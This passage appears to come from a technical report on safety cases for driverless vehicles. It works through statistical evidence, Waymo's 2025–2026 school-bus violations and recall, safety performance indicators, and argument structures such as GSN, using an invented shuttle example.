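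Suppose a fleet causes one death a year in ordinary crashes, and each year there is also a 2% chance that a bad update kills 50 people. The bad update adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 expected death a year, which doubles the fleet's net risk. But there is a 90% chance that no such disaster happens in five years, so the fleet's record will probably show only half its true risk. Driving more miles each year does not help, because this risk depends on the number of updates. If the company has released 50 updates without a disaster, the same rule gives an upper limit of 3/50, or 6%, on the chance that the next one causes a disaster. No developer could accept a 6% chance, so the argument that shared failures are rare enough has to rest on something other than miles, such as releasing each update to a few cars first and being able to withdraw it quickly.

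## Showing that the other constraints are met, before and after release

A fleet's injury rate doesn't show whether its cars stop for school buses or keep out of firefighters' way, so each constraint needs its own evidence. The developer has to keep collecting that evidence after release, because a claim that was true at first can become false after an update or a move to a new city.

### Matching the evidence to the constraint

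| Kind of constraint | Evidence that fits | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clearing a fire engine's path | Scenario tests on a track and in simulation | How the car behaves in the situations tested, including rare and dangerous ones | How it behaves in situations that nobody thought to test |
| Traffic rules, such as stopping for school buses | Violations per encounter on the road | How often the cars break the rule in real traffic | Violations that nobody recorded |
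| Risk transfer | Injury rates for each group, compared with human drivers | A large change for a large group | A change for a small group, until the fleet has driven a very long way |
| Process, such as training remote staff | Audits | Whether the company did what it promised | Whether that made the cars safe |

A developer might simulate a million encounters with a fire engine. If the car clears the path every time, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate of at most 3 in a million, but only for the simulated encounters. Before applying that figure to a city, the developer has to check the simulator against track trials and confirm that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

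The tests also have to include the remote staff who help the car. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation that left out the remote staff could have counted this encounter as a success.

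Audits have a different weakness. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) from Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, describes a board of senior managers that approves each software release and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor can check that the board met and saw the evidence, but the board may still have made a bad decision.

### No violations in 3,000 encounters

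Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses and passes none of them illegally. By the same rule, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass at most 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1% of the buses they meet.

A large fleet can collect this much evidence quickly. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer has spoken of thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, the test takes one week, whereas the equivalent test for deaths takes 222 million miles. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean three violations a week. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters, or almost two years.

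The calculation assumes that someone notices every violation. If the developer's monitoring catches only half of them, a clean record supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The developer's logs may miss the worst failures, because software that doesn't recognise a school bus may record neither the encounter nor the violation. Cameras on the buses would still catch these failures.

The encounters also have to include the kinds of street and the times of day that the claim covers.

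### Detecting harm to a small group

To test a constraint on risk transfer, an analyst compares the number of injuries the fleet causes in a group with the number that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Suppose human drivers would have caused nine. A fleet that was no more dangerous than human drivers to that group would cause 15 or more by chance less than 5% of the time, so the analyst can treat 15 as a warning. A fleet that doubled the harm would cause 18 on average, and would cause 15 or more about 79% of the time. The analyst therefore needs the fleet to drive far enough that human drivers would have caused about nine injuries in the group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

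The table applies this to Waymo's human benchmarks for injury crashes and to the national rate of pedestrian deaths. It assumes that wheelchair users are involved in 1% of injury crashes with pedestrians.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 34 | 26 million |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 24 | 38 million |
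| Injury crashes with wheelchair users | 0.34 | 2.6 billion |
| Pedestrian deaths | 0.25 | 3.6 billion |

At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take almost 13 years to drive the distance needed for wheelchair users. Meanwhile, the fleet-wide average would hide a doubled risk to them. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about one injury crash with a wheelchair user, so doubling the risk would add about one crash. Waymo's total would rise from 183 injury crashes to 184, against 1,024 for human drivers, and the reduction would still be 82%. The reduction for pedestrians would fall only from about 92% to 91%.

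To find problems before they show up in the injury count, the developer can track events that are more common than injuries, such as its cars passing close to a wheelchair user at speed. It can also stage crossings with wheelchairs on a test track. Neither method measures injuries directly.

Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer should therefore name the groups in advance and investigate any alarm before concluding that the cars have harmed anyone.

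### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

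Austin's school district reviewed footage from its bus cameras and found 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

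#### The cause and the fix

Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved the car on, so the rule against obstructing buses overrode the rule that protects the children getting off them.

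Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. An updated version reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, with the last updated eight weeks after the first known case.

The school district reported five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which it sent while the update was still reaching the fleet. In a memo of 20 November, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News), the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars obeyed the law. Waymo refused. In Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

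On 5 December Waymo announced a recall, but said that its fixes were already sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but changed none of them, because they all already had the update.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had described, in which a car stops and then moves off too soon. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or had not yet been traced to this fault. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that Waymo's explanation does not fit many of the videos, which show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed.

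#### Whether the violations stopped

They became less frequent in Austin but continued. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, and The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets by early March.

| Period | New violations in Austin | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 15 November to mid-January | 5 | 0.6 |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 1 | 0.1 |

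The middle period includes school holidays, so the first drop is smaller than it looks. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Audacy, and the NTSB added it to an investigation it had opened in January. The 12 January violation, in which the remote employee gave the wrong answer, had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall notice, so fixing the software's predictions would not have prevented it.

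On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

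NHTSA's statement is compatible with a partly successful fix. The period after the fix was several times as long as the period before it, so most incidents could fall there even if the rate had dropped. In Austin, though, most of the violations that the district made public came before the fix. NHTSA therefore probably knows of many later incidents that haven't been made public, unless it counted differently from the district. Waymo or NHTSA would have to publish violations per encounter for each software release to show whether the fix lowered the rate. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

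#### The argument from the overall record

Waymo answered the criticism partly by pointing to its safety record. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but conceded that "our behavior should be better", according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The company also stressed that none of the incidents involved a collision and said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

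The pedestrian figure is good evidence about net risk but almost no evidence about the risk to children getting off school buses. These children account for so few pedestrian injuries that their risk could rise several times over without visibly changing the total.

The claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses is relevant and might be true. On 12 January, Waymo's car was the first to stop, and five human drivers passed the same bus. But to support the claim, Waymo would need to show how often its cars and human drivers each commit violations per encounter with a school bus.

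Koopman argues that human drivers do better, because Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about 1 per 100 for human drivers. Comparing per car is too harsh on Waymo, because a robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week. If a private car drives 250, Waymo's rate per mile is three times the human rate, not twelve, and the gap could be smaller still if robotaxis are busier when school buses are out. Koopman also cites the district's finding that 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. This may be because people learn from tickets, but someone who rarely meets a school bus is unlikely to get two tickets in a few months anyway.

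#### Whether Waymo should have stopped

Koopman mainly argues that once Waymo knew its cars were handling stopped school buses badly, it should have removed such buses from the operational design domain until it could show that it had solved the problem. This argument does not depend on those comparisons.

The halt the district requested might have increased injury crashes, as a rough calculation shows. Two hundred cars each driving 1,000 miles a week cover 200,000 miles. If a third of those miles fall within the hours the district named, a halt would remove about 67,000 miles a week. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so if people drove all those miles instead, there would be about 0.2 more injury crashes a week, or one every five weeks. At 1.5 violations a week, the halt would reduce injury crashes only if at least one violation in seven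 injured a child.

The halt would probably have done less harm than calculated, because nobody needs to replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty. The calculation also counts a child's death as one injury. Even so, someone who looks only at net risk could reasonably have refused the halt, while someone who treats stopping for school buses as a constraint would have had to restrict the cars.

A narrower restriction would greatly reduce the conflict. Koopman suggests keeping cars away from scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, which school districts publish, or putting safety drivers in the cars. If avoiding the stops removed 2% of the fleet's miles, there would be about one extra injury crash in 80 weeks. Waymo has restricted its cars in other cases. In April 2026, for example, it tightened their weather limits while it developed a permanent fix for another defect, according to NHTSA. Whichever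 view of safety a company holds, it should look for such a restriction before arguing about a complete halt.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. UL 4600 requires developers to use these indicators, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains. A count of hard braking becomes an indicator only when someone attaches it to a claim and decides what value would cast doubt on that claim.

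Developers can also attach indicators to the assumptions behind a claim. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes this as a way to measure whether a safety case remains valid. Waymo's cars rely on remote staff to answer questions about school buses, so one useful indicator would be the share of their answers that are wrong. A second employee could estimate this share by rechecking a sample of the recordings each day.

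Suppose the claim is that cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet encounters 12,000 such buses in four weeks, the limit is 12 violations. The responses below are invented, but the ranges follow from the statistics.

| Violations in 12,000 encounters | What the count shows, at 95% confidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The claim holds | Investigate each violation and keep driving |
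| 7 to 18 | Neither that the claim holds nor that it fails | Keep cars away from bus stops at pick-up times until engineers find the cause |
| 19 or more | The claim is false | Stop driving in school-run hours, or return to an earlier release |

The middle range is wide, and the company has to decide in advance what to do there. If it waits for proof that the claim is false, it will accept up to 18 violations every four weeks. Before release, the developer had to show that the claim was true, and it makes sense to keep that burden on the developer afterwards. The fleet should therefore lose permission to do whatever the claim covers when the data no longer support the claim, even if they don't prove it false.

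For the most serious events, such as a car moving with a person underneath it, a single case should be enough for the company to consider stopping the fleet. But stopping every car over one slow response to a siren would probably cause more harm than it prevented. The restriction should depend on how severe the next event could be, how likely it is before a fix arrives, and how much harm the restriction would do.

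The company should choose these responses before release, when no one is under pressure to keep the service running. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, for example, pairs a system that monitors customers' cars for unexpected behaviour with precautionary measures that BMW sets beforehand.

The recall notice suggests Waymo already had a suitable indicator by October 2025, because its engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The company responded with a software fix but no restriction. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall, which suggests it judged the problem at least partly against human driving.

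Developers also need a rule for resuming operation after a breach. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive into construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). By July it had also suspended freeway driving (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The cars later returned to freeways, and in November California ordered them off again after more trouble in construction zones. To lift a restriction, a developer should have to produce evidence of the same quality as for a first release, including tests of the situation that caused the breach.

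### What an update does to the evidence

The school bus fault shows why a developer can't judge the effects of an update only from what was changed. Engineers altered how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, and cars that had been waiting for school buses began to drive past them. A developer who reran only the prediction tests could have missed this.

| Evidence | After a software update | After a move to a new city |
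|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests and simulation | Rerun all of them on the new release | Add local roads, vehicles and laws |
| Violation rates | Start a new count | Start a new count |
| Injury rates by group | Pool releases, since each has too few injuries, and say so | Pool cities with similar roads and road users |
| Audits | Still count if the processes are unchanged | Extend to local depots and to training for local emergency crews |
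| Records of what the cars meet on the road | Still count, and can supply new test scenarios | Collect again |

Old violation rates become weaker evidence with each update. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its cars met the limit before an update, and 95% sure that the update made nothing worse. In the worst case these doubts add up, and the developer can be only 90% sure that the new release meets the limit. After ten such updates without new evidence, its confidence could be as low as 45%. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious Bayesian method for carrying some old evidence across a change, but observing new encounters addresses the problem more directly.

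Constraints on behaviour are easier to test than a limit on deaths. A fleet that meets 3,000 school buses a week can test a new release against the 0.1% limit in a week, whereas no release stays in service long enough to test its death rate. But the whole fleet has to run the new software to collect the evidence that quickly. If the developer installs it on only a tenth of the cars as a precaution, the same test takes ten weeks. An urgent fix can't wait that long, so the developer has to rely more on simulation and restrict the cars until they have met enough buses.

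Motional reviews its safety case whenever it changes the software, the hardware or the area it serves, and when monitoring or an investigation reveals a problem. These are sensible times for a review, provided that the review can end in a decision not to release.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

These indicators work only for constraints that someone has written down. Waymo could count illegal passes because the law on school buses is clear. If a developer has never considered that its cars might block an ambulance, its safety case will have no claim or indicator for this, and its monitoring won't flag it however often it happens.

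People outside the company often notice violations first. Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, and the district checked its footage only after the news from Atlanta. It had the footage because its buses carried cameras to catch human drivers who passed them illegally. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, but that is evidence of safe driving only if someone there was recording violations.

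Cities can collect reports more systematically. The Texas Tribune found that Austin's public dashboard listed 230 problems with self-driving cars between 2023 and March 2026, including near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. In 2024 the city recorded only two collisions involving a self-driving car. A developer who studied only the collisions would have been unlikely to discover what police officers and fire crews were complaining about.

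Near-miss analysis inside the company can help too, especially if it starts from events that aren't tied to a particular constraint. BMW's framework gives the example of a team that works around the clock to examine every emergency stop its cars make by themselves. A robotaxi company could do the same with every unplanned stop, call to remote staff and ticket. Someone reading through the stops may notice that many are outside fire stations, even though nobody had asked about that.

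A developer can also estimate how many events go undetected by comparing two independent sources. Suppose its own monitoring finds 30 illegal passes, cameras on the buses find 20, and 15 appear in both. The developer found 15 of the cameras' 20, or 75%, so its 30 are probably about 75% of the true total, which would make that total about 40. The two sources together found 35, so about five appear in neither. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same events, such as passes that the software fails to recognise and that involve buses without cameras.

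This method works only for events that someone already knows how to recognise. To find others, the developer can track how many reports from outsiders match no claim in the safety case. If most reports in a month match none, the case's list of constraints is too short. But a low number may only mean that the people affected do not know where to complain.

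## Writing the argument and deciding on release

Once a developer has crash rates, violation counts, trial records and audit reports, someone has to write down why this evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe. Someone else then has to decide whether the argument is strong enough to justify putting the system on the road.

### How to write an argument down

Many safety engineers use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of tree diagram that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace GSN to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of everyday argument emphasises why evidence supports a claim.

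| Element | What the writer puts in it | What the writer asserts by linking it to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | If the smaller goals below are all true, this one is true |
| Strategy | How the writer divides a goal into smaller ones | The division leaves nothing out |
| Context | Definitions and conditions, such as streets and weather | These are the right conditions for judging the goal |
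| Assumption | Something the writer accepts without proof | The goal depends on it |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The evidence is accurate, relevant and sufficient |

The links in the argument need the most care, because a reader can check a test report but must judge whether it is enough to support a goal. Where a link or an element needs its own justification, the writer can mark it with a black square, called an assurance claim point, and argue separately that readers should trust it.

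In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), the main alternative to GSN, a written argument links each claim to its support, so the writer has to give a reason for every step. In GSN, writers can leave out the equivalent element, the strategy. But the basic form of CAE has no separate symbol for context, so writers have to include the conditions in the wording of the claims.

A developer who writes the safety case after building the system may find a flaw that requires a redesign. The usual remedy, described in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021), is to write preliminary, interim and operational versions of the case during development, adding detail each time.

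### An argument for a driverless shuttle

Here is an invented example. An operator wants to replace the minibuses between a railway station and a hospital with twelve driverless shuttles. It has agreed on five constraints with the city, the ambulance service and local disability groups:

- C1: The shuttles have no more injury crashes per mile than the minibuses, which have 2.5 per million miles.
- C2: A shuttle takes more than 10 seconds to clear an ambulance's path in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters.
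- C3: After touching a person, a shuttle stays still until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it or against it.
- C4: The shuttles put wheelchair users and blind pedestrians at no more risk than the minibuses do.
- C5: The shuttles run at most 1 in 10,000 of the red lights they meet.

The top of the argument looks like this:

- Goal G1: The shuttles meet constraints C1 to C5.
- Context: Release 8 of the software, on the route between the station and the hospital, at up to 30 km/h, without snow or ice.
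- Strategy: Show that the shuttles meet each constraint separately.

The strategy leads to five smaller goals, one for each constraint.

| Goal | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the goal | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2: They meet C1 | The shuttles drove 1.5 million miles with attendants aboard and had no injury crashes. The attendants took over 40 times, and simulations of what would otherwise have happened produced no injuries either | By the 3/n rule, the rate is at most 2 per million miles | Release 8 is no more dangerous than the earlier releases that drove most of those miles |
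| G3: They meet C2 | No failures in 3,000 simulated encounters, which engineers based on a year of ambulance journeys. 200 staged encounters on the route gave similar times | The rate is at most 3 in 3,000 | Next year's ambulance journeys will be similar |
| G4: They meet C3 | The brakes locked in all 300 staged collisions with dummies. An audit of the remote staff who release the brakes found no errors | A shuttle can't move until a person releases its brakes | The sensors detect every contact, however light |
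| G5: They meet C4 | In 600 staged crossings, the shuttles passed dummies with wheelchairs or white canes no closer and no faster than the minibuses pass real people | A slower pass at a greater distance leaves more time to react | Close, fast passes are a good guide to injuries |
| G6: They meet C5 | Release 8 met 30,000 red lights and ran none | The rate is at most 3 in 30,000 | The staff who reviewed the video missed nothing |

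A sceptical reader can now see which parts of the argument to challenge. If one of the 40 simulated takeovers had ended in an injury, the factor of 3 would rise to 4.7. The limit for G2 would then be 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, and the goal would fail. G5 is the weakest branch because it relies on an assumption about what leads to injuries and contains no injury data.

The doubts about G2, G3 and G6 also add up. Each holds with 95% confidence, so in the worst case the operator can be only 85% confident that all three hold. To be 95% confident in all three together, the operator needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the factor from 3 to 4.1. For ambulances, that means 4,100 encounters without a failure instead of 3,000.

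### The same shuttles judged by net risk

An operator who defines safety by net risk would write a different top:

- Goal N1: Replacing the minibuses with the shuttles does not increase total expected harm.
- Strategy: Add up the harm from each and compare the totals.
- Goal N2: The shuttles have at most 0.8 injury crashes a year.
- Goal N3: The minibuses have 1 injury crash a year.
- Goal N4: Any other harm from the shuttles is no larger than the difference, 0.2.

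N2 and N3 assume 400,000 miles a year, and N2 uses the same evidence as G2. The branches for C3, C4 and C5 become unnecessary, and the branch for C2 shrinks to one entry under N4. Suppose the shuttles meet 5,000 ambulances a year, and 1 in 100 long delays harms a patient as badly as an injury crash. C2 allows 5 long delays a year, which add 0.05 to the total, while N4 allows 20, which add 0.2. Under N4, the operator could release shuttles that cause four times as many long delays as C2 allows.

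Other failures, such as a doubled risk to wheelchair users, would barely affect the total. If a shuttle dragged someone after a collision, the dragging would add nothing to the total, because the argument counts crashes and the collision is already counted. The operator could fix this by weighting crashes by severity, but running red lights would still count only when it led to a crash.

The net-risk argument also needs a figure for the harm that a delay causes, and the 1 in 100 above is only a guess.

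However, the constraint argument also leaves out a risk. If the shuttles fail C4, the minibuses will go on injuring people while engineers fix the problem. The operator can add this as context. Here, waiting would lead to about one extra injury crash every five years, or more if the shuttles are safer than the evidence can yet show.

### Whether the list of constraints is complete

G1 is not yet the claim that the operator needs. Under the constraint definition, a system is acceptably safe if it meets every safety constraint, and G1 covers only five. To conclude that the shuttles are acceptably safe, the operator needs another goal:

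- Goal G7: C1 to C5 include every constraint that stakeholders have good reason to impose.

Writers of safety cases can easily fail to argue explicitly that their list of constraints is complete, because a neat list looks complete. The net-risk argument needs a similar goal, since its writers may have left out a kind of harm. Omissions there are less serious because an omitted harm changes the total risk only by its own size, whereas a single omitted constraint can make the claim of acceptable safety false.

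Nobody can prove G7, but the operator can support it with:

- a record of whom it consulted, what they asked for, and why it turned any demand down
- a hazard analysis, such as STPA, that traces every loss to at least one constraint
- a comparison with lists that other people wrote, such as the prompts in UL 4600
- a test against complaints that nobody used when writing the list

Austin's public dashboard, which lists 230 reported problems with self-driving cars, could provide such a test. The list of constraints C1 to C5 fails it, because some of the complaints are about cars that ignored police officers, which none of the five covers. The operator therefore has to add a sixth. If every problem had fallen under C1 to C5, the operator could have said with 95% confidence that at most 1.3% of such problems (3 ÷ 230) lay outside the list.

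Even a clean result would cover only reported problems, so the operator should also commit to restricting the shuttles if a later complaint reveals a serious danger that the constraints don't address.

York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) comes close to requiring G7. Its top-level diagram has an assurance claim point on the list of hazardous scenarios, so an engineer has to argue separately that the list is complete and correct. The diagram also calls for an argument that the definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable. G7 would go here, but SACE supplies no pattern for this argument and takes the definition and the acceptance criteria as given. An engineer who follows SACE may therefore argue at length that the list of scenarios is complete, but simply assume that no constraint is missing.

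### What other published structures would add

The shuttle argument also falls short of SACE, whose top claim has two parts: that the system is safe within its defined operating context, and that it remains safe outside it. G1 covers only the first part. If snow starts to fall halfway to the hospital, G1 no longer applies, and the argument doesn't cover what the shuttle does next. The operator has to show that the shuttle detects the snow and gets its passengers somewhere safe.

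SACE focuses on individual systems and on work before release, so the operator would need a further argument about several shuttles blocking the hospital entrance together. York has a companion method, AMLAS, for machine-learning components such as the software that detects pedestrians. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies*, organisations in several fields use both methods to write safety cases.

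#### Average performance and particular scenarios

Almost everything in the shuttle argument is about the vehicles. Loba and colleagues, who drew on a German project on driverless trucks, call this the product argument. They would add several others:

- a process argument, that the organisation is able to develop and run such vehicles
- a conformance argument, that it follows the relevant voluntary standards
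- a compliance argument, that it obeys the law
- a contextualisation argument, which explains the system and its terms to outsiders
- a soundness argument, which explains how the writers dealt with doubts about their own reasoning

Within the product argument, Loba and colleagues separate global acceptance criteria from scenario-based ones. A global criterion, such as C1, limits risk averaged over all of a fleet's driving, while a scenario-based criterion, such as C3, limits risk in a particular situation. A developer has to meet both kinds, so low average risk does not make up for a dangerous scenario. This brings the structure close to the constraint view. The developer also has to argue that scenarios nobody has identified carry too little risk to break any criterion, a goal the shuttle argument lacks.

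People still make trade-offs when they set the thresholds. Loba and colleagues point out that the physical risk society accepts depends partly on how much mobility it is willing to give up, since a slower vehicle is usually safer. They plan to study how developers could budget risk across different kinds of harm.

#### What the standards leave open

The standards don't prescribe a structure. UL 4600 has criteria for judging a finished safety case but, as Loba and colleagues note, no process for building one. The newer ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, testing and operation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends combining the two, using UL 4600 for the framework of claims and ISO/TS 5083 for the risk criteria and testing methods.

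ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles …* (2025), includes "quantitative risk balance" only as an example of how to set acceptance criteria, so a developer can follow the document without making net risk the test of safety. Its examples of what a developer has to arrange outside the vehicle include instructions for first responders. The shuttle operator needs these too, because C2 may depend on ambulance crews knowing how to move a stuck shuttle.

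#### Who benefits and who bears the risk

C1 to C5 ignore the minibus drivers, who will lose their jobs. Porter and colleagues designed their pattern to bring such people in. Its top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The writer first draws up three tables, which list who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose freedom the system restricts. The argument then has to establish that:

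1. no group bears only risk, no group that gains very little goes uncompensated, and the system does not unduly restrict anyone's freedom
2. the system does not entrench existing inequalities
3. the affected groups, or people they trust, agree with a team of specialists that the overall distribution is fair

Porter and colleagues treat Step 1 as a constraint and would not deploy a system whose developer could not meet it. Step 3 allows bargaining. In their example of a city-centre robotaxi service, residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse. Human taxi drivers might receive retraining.

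Of these structures, only this one uses fairness to support the top claim directly, but it is the hardest to apply. Anyone can object to a shuttle, but only reasonable objections count, so someone has to decide which are reasonable. Porter and colleagues suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, should stop powerful groups from dominating the discussion. They concede that nobody has settled how to measure many of the benefits and non-physical harms.

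*Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the same pattern to an AI voice agent in healthcare. York researchers have since proposed a broader whole-system structure, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as balanced, integrated and grounded.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that no other self-driving company has published as much detail about how it decides that its vehicles are ready. The shuttle argument is about one release of the software on one route, while Waymo's safety case is about its "safety framework", the set of principles, test methods and decision procedures it uses to approve each release. The safety case argues that if staff apply the framework properly, the releases they approve will be free of unreasonable risk. Waymo therefore does not have to write a new argument for each update, but a flaw in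 the framework could affect every release.

#### Three layers of hazard

In Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Waymo's safety staff sort hazards into three layers:

- **Architectural:** hazards built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot that results from where engineers placed the sensors.
- **Behavioural:** hazards from the way the vehicle drives, such as passing other road users too closely.
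- **In-service operational:** other hazards of running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

The layers can overlap. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in January 2026 after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer, the hazard was both behavioural and operational.

For the behavioural layer, Waymo maps each test method along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one
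- whether the test concerns obeying rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether the result describes single events or an average

For example, Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover only conflicts that other road users start. The map shows this gap, so staff know they need another method to cover conflicts that the car starts. This helps support a claim of completeness. But none of the map's five dimensions covers who gets hurt, so a developer could fill in the whole map without finding out whether wheelchair users fare worse than other pedestrians.

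#### The twelve criteria for release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge a release. The last column below is an assessment of how far good results can make up for bad ones within each criterion.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Room for trade-offs within it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with each cause that exceeds its risk target | Little, since engineers compare each cause with a target |
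| 2. Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Little, since each serious weakness needs its own response |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests | Some, since a failed requirement can remain if its risk is very low |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Whether the software handles other people's mistakes as well as a model of an attentive driver | Within a group of scenarios but not between groups, since each has a minimum score |
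| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | A lot, since different kinds of crash count towards the same rate |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Some, since each rate averages over many stops |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores for groups of scenarios, and violation rates for the rules that matter most | Some within each score or rate |
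| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | A lot, since staff make an overall judgement |
| 9. High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and how often new ones turn up | Some, though key situations have minimum requirements |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible outcome | Little, since staff have to resolve each bug in scope |
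| 11. Risk management | Individual risks that remain above "very low" | Some, since reviewers can approve a risk that remains |
| 12. Field safety | New problems in service | Little, since one serious problem can lead to a suspension |

Criterion 5 is close to a test of positive risk balance. Most of the others cover things that an average crash rate could hide, so Waymo's list resembles a list of constraints, though it is less specific than C1 to C5. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance would presumably count under criterion 6, which includes "delays to other vehicles" but does not mention emergency vehicles. Limits on delays to emergency vehicles would have to appear in Waymo's internal targets.

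The operational layer also gets less direct testing than the behavioural one. Only criteria 1, 3, 11 and 12 cover it, and Favarò and colleagues give those four as examples of criteria based partly on whether staff completed a process. Waymo reviews operational readiness separately, but none of the twelve criteria limits how often remote staff may give a car a wrong answer.

#### Who decides, and what they may trade off

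Three groups of Waymo staff take part in the decision:

1. Each test method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the new release performed.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation, and later approves or rejects the release.

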